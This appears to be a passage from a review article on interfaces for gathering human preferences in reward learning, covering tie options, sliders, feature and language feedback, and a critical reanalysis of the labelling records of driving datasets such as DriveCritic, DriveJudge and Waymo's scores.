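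Evidence about tie buttons for robot behaviour comes mostly from simulation. In *Asking Easy Questions*, an "About Equal" option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers, but this result follows from the tie model used to simulate the raters. In that model, raters facing a difference of 1 pick the worse clip 27% of the time when δ is 0 and 12% when δ is 1. The paper's human participants had no tie option. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which fits a similar model, lists the lack of human-labelled preference data with ties as a limitation.

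Such data could also show which tie model is right. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two candidates. Rao and Kupper's model (1967) has the same form as the formulas above. Davidson's model (1970) makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two preference probabilities, which leaves the odds between A and B unchanged. At a difference of 1 and δ = 1, raters who still choose a winner pick the better clip 81% of the time under Rao and Kupper's model. Under Davidson's they pick it 73% of the time, the same as without the tie button. Both models predict fewer answers that name a winner when the button is available, but only Rao and Kupper's predicts that those answers will be more accurate. Showing people the same pairs with and without the button would distinguish the two models.

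### How much better

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* replaces the buttons with a slider that runs from −1 (strongly prefer one clip) to 1 (strongly prefer the other). If a rater picks waiting over overtaking with a button, the program learns only which clip she prefers. If she sets the slider to 0.4, it also learns that the difference between the clips is 40% of the difference that would make her push the slider to the end. The paper proves that, without noise, the worst-case error with the slider is never larger than with plain choices on the same queries.

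People differ in how strong a preference must be before they move the slider all the way to the end. Suppose the largest possible difference between two drives is 10, and two clips differ by 2.5. A rater who reserves the end for the largest difference sets the slider at 0.25. Another, who considers 2.5 a strong preference, sets it at 1. If a program interpreted both ratings by the first rater's scale, it would calculate a difference of 10 from the second, even though the raters agree on the difference. The researchers therefore gave each person a saturation parameter, the fraction of the largest difference at which the slider reaches the end, and estimated it together with the reward weights. This corrects for differences between people, but not for someone who becomes stricter during a session, which can also happen when people rate single clips.

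People may also use the slider to express confidence. A rater might be certain that one drive is slightly better because it arrives half a second sooner. She might also suspect that one pass was much worse than another but be unsure because a van hid the oncoming lane. If she sets the slider near the middle both times, the program treats both as small differences. Asking about strength of preference and confidence separately would distinguish the cases but add a question.

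The researchers first simulated raters in a driving task with ten features, comparing the slider with a choice of A, B or "About Equal". After 20 queries selected by information gain, alignment with the true weights was 0.77 with choices and 0.86 with the slider (the appendix gives 0.79 and 0.90). The relative reward of the resulting behaviour was already 0.97 with choices, which left little room for improvement, and rose to 1 with the slider. In the appendix's figures, ten slider answers gave about as much alignment as 20 choices, so even if each slider query took twice as long, the total answering time would be about the same.

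But the simulated raters placed the slider much more precisely than people seem to. The main simulations used random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, while a pilot with three people suggested 0.35. With an error of 0.35, someone who means to set the slider at 0.25 will land on the wrong side of the middle about 24% of the time. The slider kept its advantage in alignment when the simulated error was 0.3.

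They then ran two user studies, with 18 and 14 participants. Participants watched videos of a robot serving a drink and answered ten queries with each method. Models trained on slider answers predicted ten further slider answers better than models trained on choices (p < 0.001). With random queries, the average log-likelihoods, where higher is better, were −36.2 for the slider and −51.2 for choices. When the program selected queries by information gain, they were −28.8 and −46.0.

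These figures may partly measure how well a model predicts where a person tends to stop the slider. The slider had 21 positions, so giving each the same probability would score −30.4, assuming natural logarithms. The models trained on choices did far worse than that, probably because choices reveal little about where a person stops the slider. The researchers anticipated a similar objection and tested the first study's models on three slider answers and three choices per person. The models trained on slider answers still scored better (p < 0.05), but half the test consisted of slider positions, so a test on choices alone would be fairer.

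Participants' ratings of the trained robot's behaviour did not differ significantly between slider training and training with choices. With random queries, they rated it 3.6 on a five-point scale after slider training and 3.9 after choices. With selected queries, the ratings were 4.5 and 4.2, respectively. The researchers suspect that the task was too easy. Participants found the slider harder to use in both studies (p < 0.01) and no more expressive. The paper reports no answer times, so it is still unknown whether people supply more information per minute with a slider.

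### Asking which feature mattered

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, asked people to compare two driving trajectories and then say which feature was most responsible for their preference. The seven features included speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. The program assumes that people usually name the feature for which the weight times the difference between the clips is largest:

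P(naming feature f) ∝ exp(β_f × weight of f × size of the difference in f)

Here, β_f is a separate rationality coefficient for the feature question. A reason helps most when several features favour the same clip. Suppose waiting is better by 3 on clearance and by 2 on lane-keeping, but worse by 2 on speed. If the rater chooses waiting, the program can infer only that clearance and lane-keeping together outweigh speed. If the rater also names clearance as the reason, the program can infer that clearance contributed more than lane-keeping. If the clips did not differ in lane-keeping, an error-free choice and an error-free reason would imply the same inequality, so the reason would add nothing.

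In simulations with 20 different true rewards, feature questions improved the learned reward on all four measures, including how the resulting car behaved, with both perfect and noisy raters. The noisy raters' error rates were based on a small pilot, in which the fitted β for the comparison itself was 1.6 with plain queries and 5.65 with feature questions. For a reward difference of 1, that means 83% and 99.6% correct answers. Naming a feature may have made people more careful, but the program also selected different pairs for the two methods. With feature questions, it chose clips that differed in very few features, which are probably easier to compare. In the noisy simulations, a gain attributed to the question may therefore have come from the choice of pairs.

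Another simulation let raters answer "I don't know" to the feature question. For one true reward, the probability that the program assigned to reward functions close to the true one rose from 0.6 to 0.8. When the program also tried to anticipate these answers when choosing queries, the probability fell to 0.23, although the researchers had expected the better model of the rater to help.

Ten students with at least a year of driving experience took part in the human study. Each answered 20 plain queries and 20 with the feature question, which they could skip. The program learned one reward function from each set. Participants then saw both resulting behaviours in ten new driving scenes and preferred the one learned with feature questions 74% of the time. They also rated it significantly higher for matching what they wanted, matching what they expected, making the car one they would like to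 ride in, and balancing safety with efficiency.

This is stronger evidence than better prediction, because people judged the driving itself. But the 74% is imprecise because it comes from ten people who each compared only one pair of learned rewards. Its standard error would be about 4 percentage points if all 100 choices were independent, and about 14 if each person had favoured the same reward in every scene.

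Basu and colleagues gave both methods the same number of queries, not the same amount of time, and they don't report how long people took. If a plain query takes 12 seconds and the feature question adds 6, then 20 queries with the feature question take as long as 30 plain ones. Participants said the extra work was worthwhile, but ten more plain queries might have closed some of the gap between the methods.

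### Saying it in words

A text box lets people mention things that aren't on a list. In Yang, Jun and colleagues' *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), a person watches a single trajectory and types a correction such as "move farther from the stove". The program represents trajectories and sentences as points in the same mathematical space, so it can add the sentence to the trajectory to get an imaginary, improved one. It then records that the person prefers the improved trajectory to the original. It also records that they prefer it to trajectories with other possible improvements, on the assumption that people mention what matters most to them.

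The program first has to learn what the sentences mean. For the study with people, Yang and colleagues prepared 321 robot trajectories and 496 sentences, many generated by a language model. In two simulated tasks, the program matched a sentence to the right direction of change 84.9% and 82.9% of the time, so it can misinterpret an answer even when the rater makes no mistake. With simulated raters, it still learned faster from sentences than from comparisons.

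Ten people then taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each gave feedback on 20 queries with each method, and half started with language. In a survey, they rated the learning process 23.9% higher on average with language. Every five queries, they also rated the trajectory with the highest learned reward, and over the whole session these ratings were significantly higher with language (p < 0.05). The language ratings dropped between the fifth and tenth queries, which the researchers attribute to the small sample or to people being more lenient early on.

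Language queries, including typing, took 11.3% less time than comparisons, but participants watched one trajectory per language query and two per comparison. If a trajectory lasts 10 seconds and choosing takes 3, a comparison takes 23 seconds. A language query would then take 20.4 seconds, leaving 10.4 for thinking and typing. Answering would take more than three times as long as choosing, and the whole saving would come from skipping the second video. Language still gave better results in less time in this task. However, the time saving doesn't account for the work of preparing the sentences, and the system can use only feedback about objects in its training data. Eight of the ten participants found comparisons convenient, and six found language convenient.

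### Choosing reasons from a list

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected human answers to 350 queries about a simulated off-road robot. In each query, the annotator chose between two trajectories and ticked one or more reasons, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. A neural network learns to predict both the preference and the reasons, whereas Basu's program uses a formula to link a reason to a weight. The researchers expect that learning to predict the reasons will improve what the network learns about preferences.

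They compared this with regularisation, which needs no extra answers from people and penalises rewards that are very large or that jump from one moment to the next. Each robot trained on its ordinary task reward plus the learned reward, weighted by 0.1 or 0.2. Three annotators then compared trajectories without knowing which policy had produced them. The last two columns give the share of these comparisons that each policy won.

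| Reward model trained with | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Blind preference, weight 0.1 | Blind preference, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Preferences and regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Compared with preferences alone, reasons helped a great deal, but regularisation helped at least as much. With regularisation in place, adding reasons made practically no difference to the annotators' verdicts, though it increased the robot's average clearance from obstacles at both weights. At the lower weight, clearance rose from 1.80 to 1.99, an increase smaller than the reported standard deviations (0.23 and 0.30). At the higher weight, it rose from 2.05 to 2.18, an increase about twice the standard deviations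 (0.05 and 0.07).

Predicting reasons may therefore work partly as another form of regularisation, by stopping the network from fitting odd details of 350 answers. Researchers could test this by shuffling the reasons among the queries before training. If shuffled reasons helped as much as real ones, the gain wouldn't depend on the reasons' content. Nayak and colleagues don't report how many people labelled the data or how long the reasons took, so the extra effort behind this modest gain is also unknown.

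### Whether naming a reason changes the preference

Basu's participants agreed strongly, averaging 6.3 on a seven-point scale, that feature questions had made them better at comparing trajectories. The questions may have reduced slips, or they may have led participants to judge by the listed features. Suppose a rater dislikes how long the car hesitates before pulling out, but hesitation isn't on the list, so she names speed. After doing this several times, she may pay more attention to speed and less to hesitation, just as charts on the screen can draw attention to what they display.

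This kind of shift could make the data look better. Basu's list contained the same features the reward function could represent, so raters who adopt those features become easier to predict, even if the car matches their original wishes less well. Asking participants to choose between finished behaviours is a partial safeguard, because they can still object to the hesitation. But Basu's participants made this choice after answering up to 20 questions about the listed features. A text box suggests fewer criteria, although it may favour those that are easy to put into words.

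In some of these experiments, even people who gave plain comparisons had already thought about their criteria. In *Asking Easy Questions*, participants ranked the features before the first query, and in the slider studies they filled in a form about their preferences for each feature. The researchers included this step to encourage consistent answers, but no group skipped it, so its effect on the preferences themselves is unknown.

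A direct test would randomly assign people to name a reason before each choice, after it, or never, and show all three groups the same pairs. Explaining a choice afterwards can't influence the first choice, so the group that explains afterwards and the group that never explains should start out alike. If naming reasons changes preferences, their choices should diverge over the session. Detecting a shift of 0.5 in the reward difference on an evenly balanced pair, which would move the split from 50–50 to 62–38, requires about 250 people per group if each person judges only one pair late in the session, and fewer if each judges several.

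## What the records of driving datasets show

Most of the experiments so far used games, simulated robots or a handful of driving clips. Companies and universities have also collected judgments about thousands of scenes from real roads, some to train driving software and others to check whether an automatic score agrees with people. Their records show how the scenes were labeled, who labeled them and how many pairs had no clear winner. But each team used only one interface, so the records can't show directly how a different one would have changed the judgments.

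### Finding moments worth judging

Raters have nothing to decide when a car follows an empty lane at the speed limit, so dataset builders search for moments when people might want different things. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, first looked for such moments by hand and found this inefficient. They then used recordings from the carmaker Li Auto in which a human driver had taken over from the software. They sorted these takeovers into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", which could be used to find similar scenes in a larger collection.

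TrajHF labels only key frames, the moments when the car's speed or direction changes. The decisive action hasn't happened yet in a frame that comes too early, and it is already under way in one that comes too late. Rules detect the key frames automatically, and people check a random sample. This method cuts recordings at events on a large scale, and it produced 4,489 clips of aggressive driving.

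A takeover shows a driver's dissatisfaction without any screen or question to influence it. But a driver who is uncomfortable and still lets the car continue leaves no record, so takeover records capture only the moments that drivers disliked enough to intervene.

TrajHF rewards a model for planning a path close to the one a human driver took in the desired style. It doesn't learn from comparisons, despite the word "feedback" in its title. People compared paths only in the final test, where five professional annotators judged 199 clips without knowing which model had planned which path. They chose the path that better matched the requested style or called the two equal. They rated the model trained with reinforcement learning better or equal in 75.2% of cases.

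That figure counts ties as successes, so it shows only that the old model won 24.8% of the time. If about half the answers were ties, the new model also won only about 25% of the time. Li and colleagues don't report the tie rate or how often the annotators agreed. They also chose the 199 clips because the old model was far from the desired style in them, and this choice favours the new model.

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched for disagreements between human drivers and EPDMS, a rule-based score that combines penalties for serious violations, such as collisions, with marks for qualities such as progress and lane keeping. A car loses its whole lane-keeping mark if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of the lane for over two seconds. A driver who sensibly steers around a stopped van can therefore score badly.

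Each DriveCritic pair contains the path that a human driver took and an artificial alternative. In 3,289 pairs, one path keeps its lane and the other makes more progress. In the remaining 2,441, the paths differ only in progress, and the human driver is always the slower one. A dataset of this kind is deliberately full of hard cases, so its error rates are weak evidence about ordinary driving.

### Who supplied the answers

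DriveCritic has 5,730 pairs, but a person judged only the 1,166 in the test set. The paper's main author, who had more than five years of research experience in autonomous driving, labelled all of them. A program had randomly assigned the two paths in each pair to A and B. The author refined a written guideline while labelling, checked the labels against it and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous. Because there was only one annotator, there is no figure for agreement between annotators, and Song and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They describe their model's input (three front camera images, an overhead map with each path drawn separately, and data such as speed) but not what the annotator saw on screen.

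No person chose between the paths in the 4,564 training pairs. The author had preferred the human driver's path in 608 (91.7%) of the 663 test pairs that set lane keeping against progress, so the researchers assumed the same preference for all 2,626 training pairs of this kind. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 labelled the other 1,938, following instructions distilled from the author's guideline. In a check on test pairs, its labels matched the author's 82% of the time.

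If the training pairs resemble the test pairs, about 218 of the assumed labels and 349 of GPT-5's labels are wrong, together 12% of the training set. The errors in the assumed labels all favor the human driver, because those labels never rank the human driver second.

The finished DriveCritic model agreed with the author's labels on 76.0% of the test pairs. Always choosing the human driver's path would have given 78.2%, although the model wasn't told which path that was. When Song and colleagues swapped A and B, the model chose the same path on 81.8% of pairs. By the consistency formula, a rater with a 10% slip rate would be about as consistent. They report no such check of the author's labels, so the consistency of those labels is unknown.

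Some preference data involve no human judgment. Muslimani and colleagues trained AI drivers for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 on 1,429 preferences for fast driving, which a program produced by comparing lap times from 56 time trials. No rater could have made a mistake, yet the reward model, which had only one adjustable weight, couldn't fit every pair. A mismatch between a model and a label therefore isn't necessarily due to rater error.

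For aggressive and timid racing, the researchers grouped 79 recordings by car and stated 118 preferences within those groups. They judged the recordings by signs such as collisions, leaving the track and attempts to overtake, and later measured the trained drivers by the same signs. The drivers trained to be aggressive collided and left the track more often than the timid ones, but this doesn't show whether spectators would call their racing aggressive.

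### The pairs that DriveJudge removed

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, reused the DriveCritic pairs and found that many had no clear winner. They cut the test set by 26%, from 1,166 pairs to 862, and the training set by 21%, from 4,564 to 3,597. Song and colleagues had already discarded the pairs they found too ambiguous. Two people worked on both DriveCritic and DriveJudge.

The paper shows one removed pair, in which both paths are safe. The car creeps forward in one and stays where it is in the other. Sun, Xie and colleagues argue that forcing a choice here adds noise, and that a good measure of driving should pick up meaningful differences. Their objection to the forced choice is fair, but a tie label would have addressed it and kept the pair.

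The published results suggest that the removals also reduced the share of labels that favour the human driver. One baseline in *DriveJudge* picks whichever path is closer to the human driver's, so in these pairs it always picks the human driver's own path. It matches the label in 608 of the 862 remaining pairs (70.53%). In the original test set, the author had preferred the human driver's path in 912 pairs. The difference is 304, exactly the number of pairs removed, so the label must have favoured the human driver in every removed pair.

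In another coincidence, the author had preferred the slower human driver in exactly 304 of the 503 test pairs that differed only in progress. The simplest explanation is that the filter removed those 304 pairs and no others.

| Test pairs that differ only in progress | Slower path preferred | Faster path preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original DriveCritic labels | 304 | 199 |
| After the removal, if this explanation is right | 0 | 199 |

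The results for EPDMS fit this explanation. EPDMS favours the faster path when nothing else differs, so it is wrong on every pair where the author preferred the slower one. Removing 304 pairs raised its accuracy from 41.4% to 56.5%, but the number of pairs it got right barely changed, from about 483 to about 487.

Sun, Xie and colleagues describe a manual search for unclear pairs and don't mention a direction. Whatever the reason, a program that learns from such a set gets no examples in which a careful person would rather wait. With the delivery van ahead and both options safe, it would learn to overtake every time, whereas ties would have taught it that waiting is often just as good.

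The two papers also disagree about where the labels came from, and therefore about whose preferences the benchmark represents. *DriveJudge* attributes the labels to GPT-4, with humans verifying them, while Song and colleagues write that the main author annotated the whole test set.

For their own dataset, Sun, Xie and colleagues abandoned comparisons. Annotators looked at stretches in which a human driver had scored badly under the rules, said whether the driving was reasonable in that context, and gave a brief reason. This avoids a forced choice, since creeping forward and waiting can both be reasonable, but it doesn't show which of two reasonable drives is better. The researchers don't report how many people answered or how often they agreed.

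The annotators labelled 10,732 segments, which the researchers divided into 33,577 two-second windows. If each window inherited its segment's label, each judgment was applied to about three windows on average, so the window labels aren't independent. One published example of unreasonable driving is a car that stays in the oncoming lane too long. A two-second window can hardly show that, so a program would have to learn the label from footage that doesn't contain the reason for it.

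### Does the path add a threat?

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, asked their raters a narrower question. Driving software has planned a path through a real scene for which an expert driver's path is known. Raters say whether the planned path adds any threat that the expert's path doesn't have, answering "yes", "no" or "not sure".

The rating screen shows three front and three rear camera images with both paths drawn into the scene, along with data on the car's motion. Raters can replay the previous second and enlarge details with a magnifier. They don't see what the other road users do next, so they have to imagine it. The team used 151 scenes from a Waymo dataset of rare and difficult situations, after removing scenes whose future was obviously uncertain.

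Five people labelled all 151 scenes, three of them researchers on the project. The researchers' answers had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 and an "overlap rate" of 79.3%, not counting scenes marked "not sure". If 79.3% were the average agreement between pairs of researchers, kappa for a yes-or-no answer couldn't have exceeded 0.59. It is therefore probably the share of scenes on which all three agreed, in which case pairs agreed about 86% of the time on average. The other two annotators were less consistent.

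Sun, Zheng and colleagues write that "interface design is crucial for stable labels", but all their raters used the same interface, so they didn't test this. They also call the expert's path essential for stable labels, but report no trial in which raters worked without it.

Their observations point more towards training. The outsiders had the same screen as the researchers but still found it hard to reconstruct the car's motion from the drawn path. Two of the three researchers were nearly as inconsistent as the outsiders at first, and improved substantially after the team added more examples to the guidance. The paper gives no agreement figures from before the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

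The disagreements offer some support for the claim about the interface. In one scene, the planned path drifts towards traffic cones, and in another, it crosses a double yellow line. Some raters judged these deviations too small to matter or missed them because they hadn't used the magnifier carefully. The median answer took 4.9 seconds, which is little time for six images. An interface that enlarged the area where the two paths separate might have prevented some of these errors, and the team could test this on the same scenes.

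The wording of the question also affects the results, because it counts threats that the software adds but not threats that it avoids. Suppose the expert passes a cyclist with half a metre to spare, and the software leaves a metre and a half but briefly crosses the centre line. A rater who follows the instructions could answer that the software added a threat, even if she would rather be in the software's car. Raters also had to consider every plausible future risk. The finding that 65% of one planner's paths added a threat therefore reflects a strict rule as well as poor driving.

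### Waymo's scores

Waymo's own ratings for these scenes work differently. According to Song and colleagues, expert annotators provide three reference paths for a scene, each with a different score. When someone tests new driving software, a program finds the reference closest to the path the software planned and bases the score on it, up to a maximum of 10. Song and colleagues object that there is no public scoring guide, so people outside Waymo can't tell what separates a 7 from an 8.

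No person looks at the path that receives the score. One set of ratings can therefore be used to test any number of planners, but this works only if nearby paths are about equally good. Sun, Zheng and colleagues show a left turn in which the planned path heads for the edge of the road and still gets a 10. They labeled 40% of the paths in the highest score group as adding a threat.

Another of their examples resembles the pair that *DriveJudge* removed. The expert waits at an intersection for the full five seconds, while both the top-rated reference and the planned path creep forward. Waymo's procedure gives the planned path a 10, but Sun, Zheng and colleagues count it as an added threat because of the crossing traffic. Sun, Xie and colleagues had considered creeping and waiting too close to judge. The scenes differ, so all three verdicts could be right, but each also follows from how the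 team defined its question.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues also argue that their labels are more stable than Waymo's scores. They compared the scenes in which two planners, Poutine and RAP, did badly. The planners shared 25% of their worst 10% of scenes by Waymo's score, while Poutine added a threat in 73% of the scenes in which RAP added one.

These figures aren't comparable because the sets differ in size. Out of 151 scenes, the threat labels cover 63 for RAP and 80 for Poutine. A random selection of 80 scenes would include 53% of RAP's. When the researchers used Waymo's score to select the worst half of the scenes for each planner, the overlap was 70%, compared with 50% expected by chance. At similar sizes, the two kinds of label do about equally well on this test.

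### The cyclist on the map

In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler display. They showed 21 people seven side-by-side pairs of short videos of a car moving across a coarse coloured map seen from above. After an introduction to the symbols, participants chose the path they preferred in each pair.

All 21 respondents avoided the path that hit a car, and 20 avoided the one that hit a pedestrian. But 7 of the 20 who answered the cyclist question chose the path that hit the cyclist. That path was also longer, so efficiency doesn't explain the choice. Pohl and colleagues suspect that the cyclist was hard to make out in the simplified picture.

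If they are right, this is a clear case of a display shifting the inferred reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, a split of 20 to 1 implies a reward difference of 3.0, and a split of 13 to 7 implies 0.6. A program trained on these answers would treat hitting a cyclist as about a fifth as bad as hitting a pedestrian. Drawing the cyclist more boldly might correct this, but the evidence comes from a single scene, and nobody has yet tested that scene with a clearer symbol.

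The survey's main result is that 84.9% of the votes matched a simple rule that puts safety first, then the distance left to the target, then the length of the path. That figure measures how often people agreed with the rule. The votes can also be used to calculate how often two participants agreed with each other, which was 77% of the time on average. This agreement ranged from 100% for the car collision to 52% for the cyclist, barely more than chance.

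The seven pairs also can't confirm that the rule should put safety before distance to the target. The reverse order matches exactly as many votes, because no pair forced participants to choose between a safer path and one that ended closer to the target.

### Comparing records without a common interface

The teams report very different kinds of figures, and only one of them published a measure of agreement between raters.

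| Record | Raters | Answers allowed | Main figure | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, test pairs | 1 | A or B | 76.0% | A trained model with the one annotator |
| Sun, Xie and colleagues, own dataset | Not reported | Reasonable or not, with a reason | 15.3% | Share of windows labelled as failures |
| Sun, Zheng and colleagues | 5 | Yes, no or not sure | κ = 0.71 | Three researchers with one another |
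| Li and colleagues, final test | 5 | A, B or equal | 75.2% | A new model with the old one |
| Pohl and colleagues | 21 | A or B | 84.9% | Participants' votes with a rule |

Even figures that measure the same thing don't show which interface is better. Two of the threat researchers, who used six camera images, agreed about 86% of the time, and two survey participants, who used a map, agreed about 77% of the time. But the researchers also had detailed guidance and could abstain, and their team had already removed the most uncertain scenes. The choice of scenes alone could produce a gap this large. Agreement in the survey would have been 93% without the cyclist scene and the two scenes in which the paths ended at different distances from the target.

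Removing hard cases can inflate a classifier's score. Sun, Zheng and colleagues trained a classifier to predict their raters' answers, and it was right 72% of the time. After they dropped the scenes on which the raters disagreed, one version was right every time. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of only 25 and 14 scenes, so the perfect score is also unreliable.

The records support the experiments in a few places. People judging real roads miss small but important details, as the FARPLS participants did with the robot arm, and the display seems to cause some of the errors in both cases. Guidance with worked examples appears to make answers more similar, much as training moved raters in the delivery game towards the rule they had learned. As in the game, more agreement may mean only that raters have adopted the project's definition. Sun, Zheng and colleagues say that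 their examples define the intended safety preference.

Other design choices rest on belief or on research in other fields. The threat study used comparisons rather than scores partly because of earlier work on rating the sentiment of texts, and it didn't also have its raters score the same paths. DriveCritic sensibly randomised A and B but reports no check of whether the annotator favoured a side. None of the teams showed the same raters the same scenes on two different screens.
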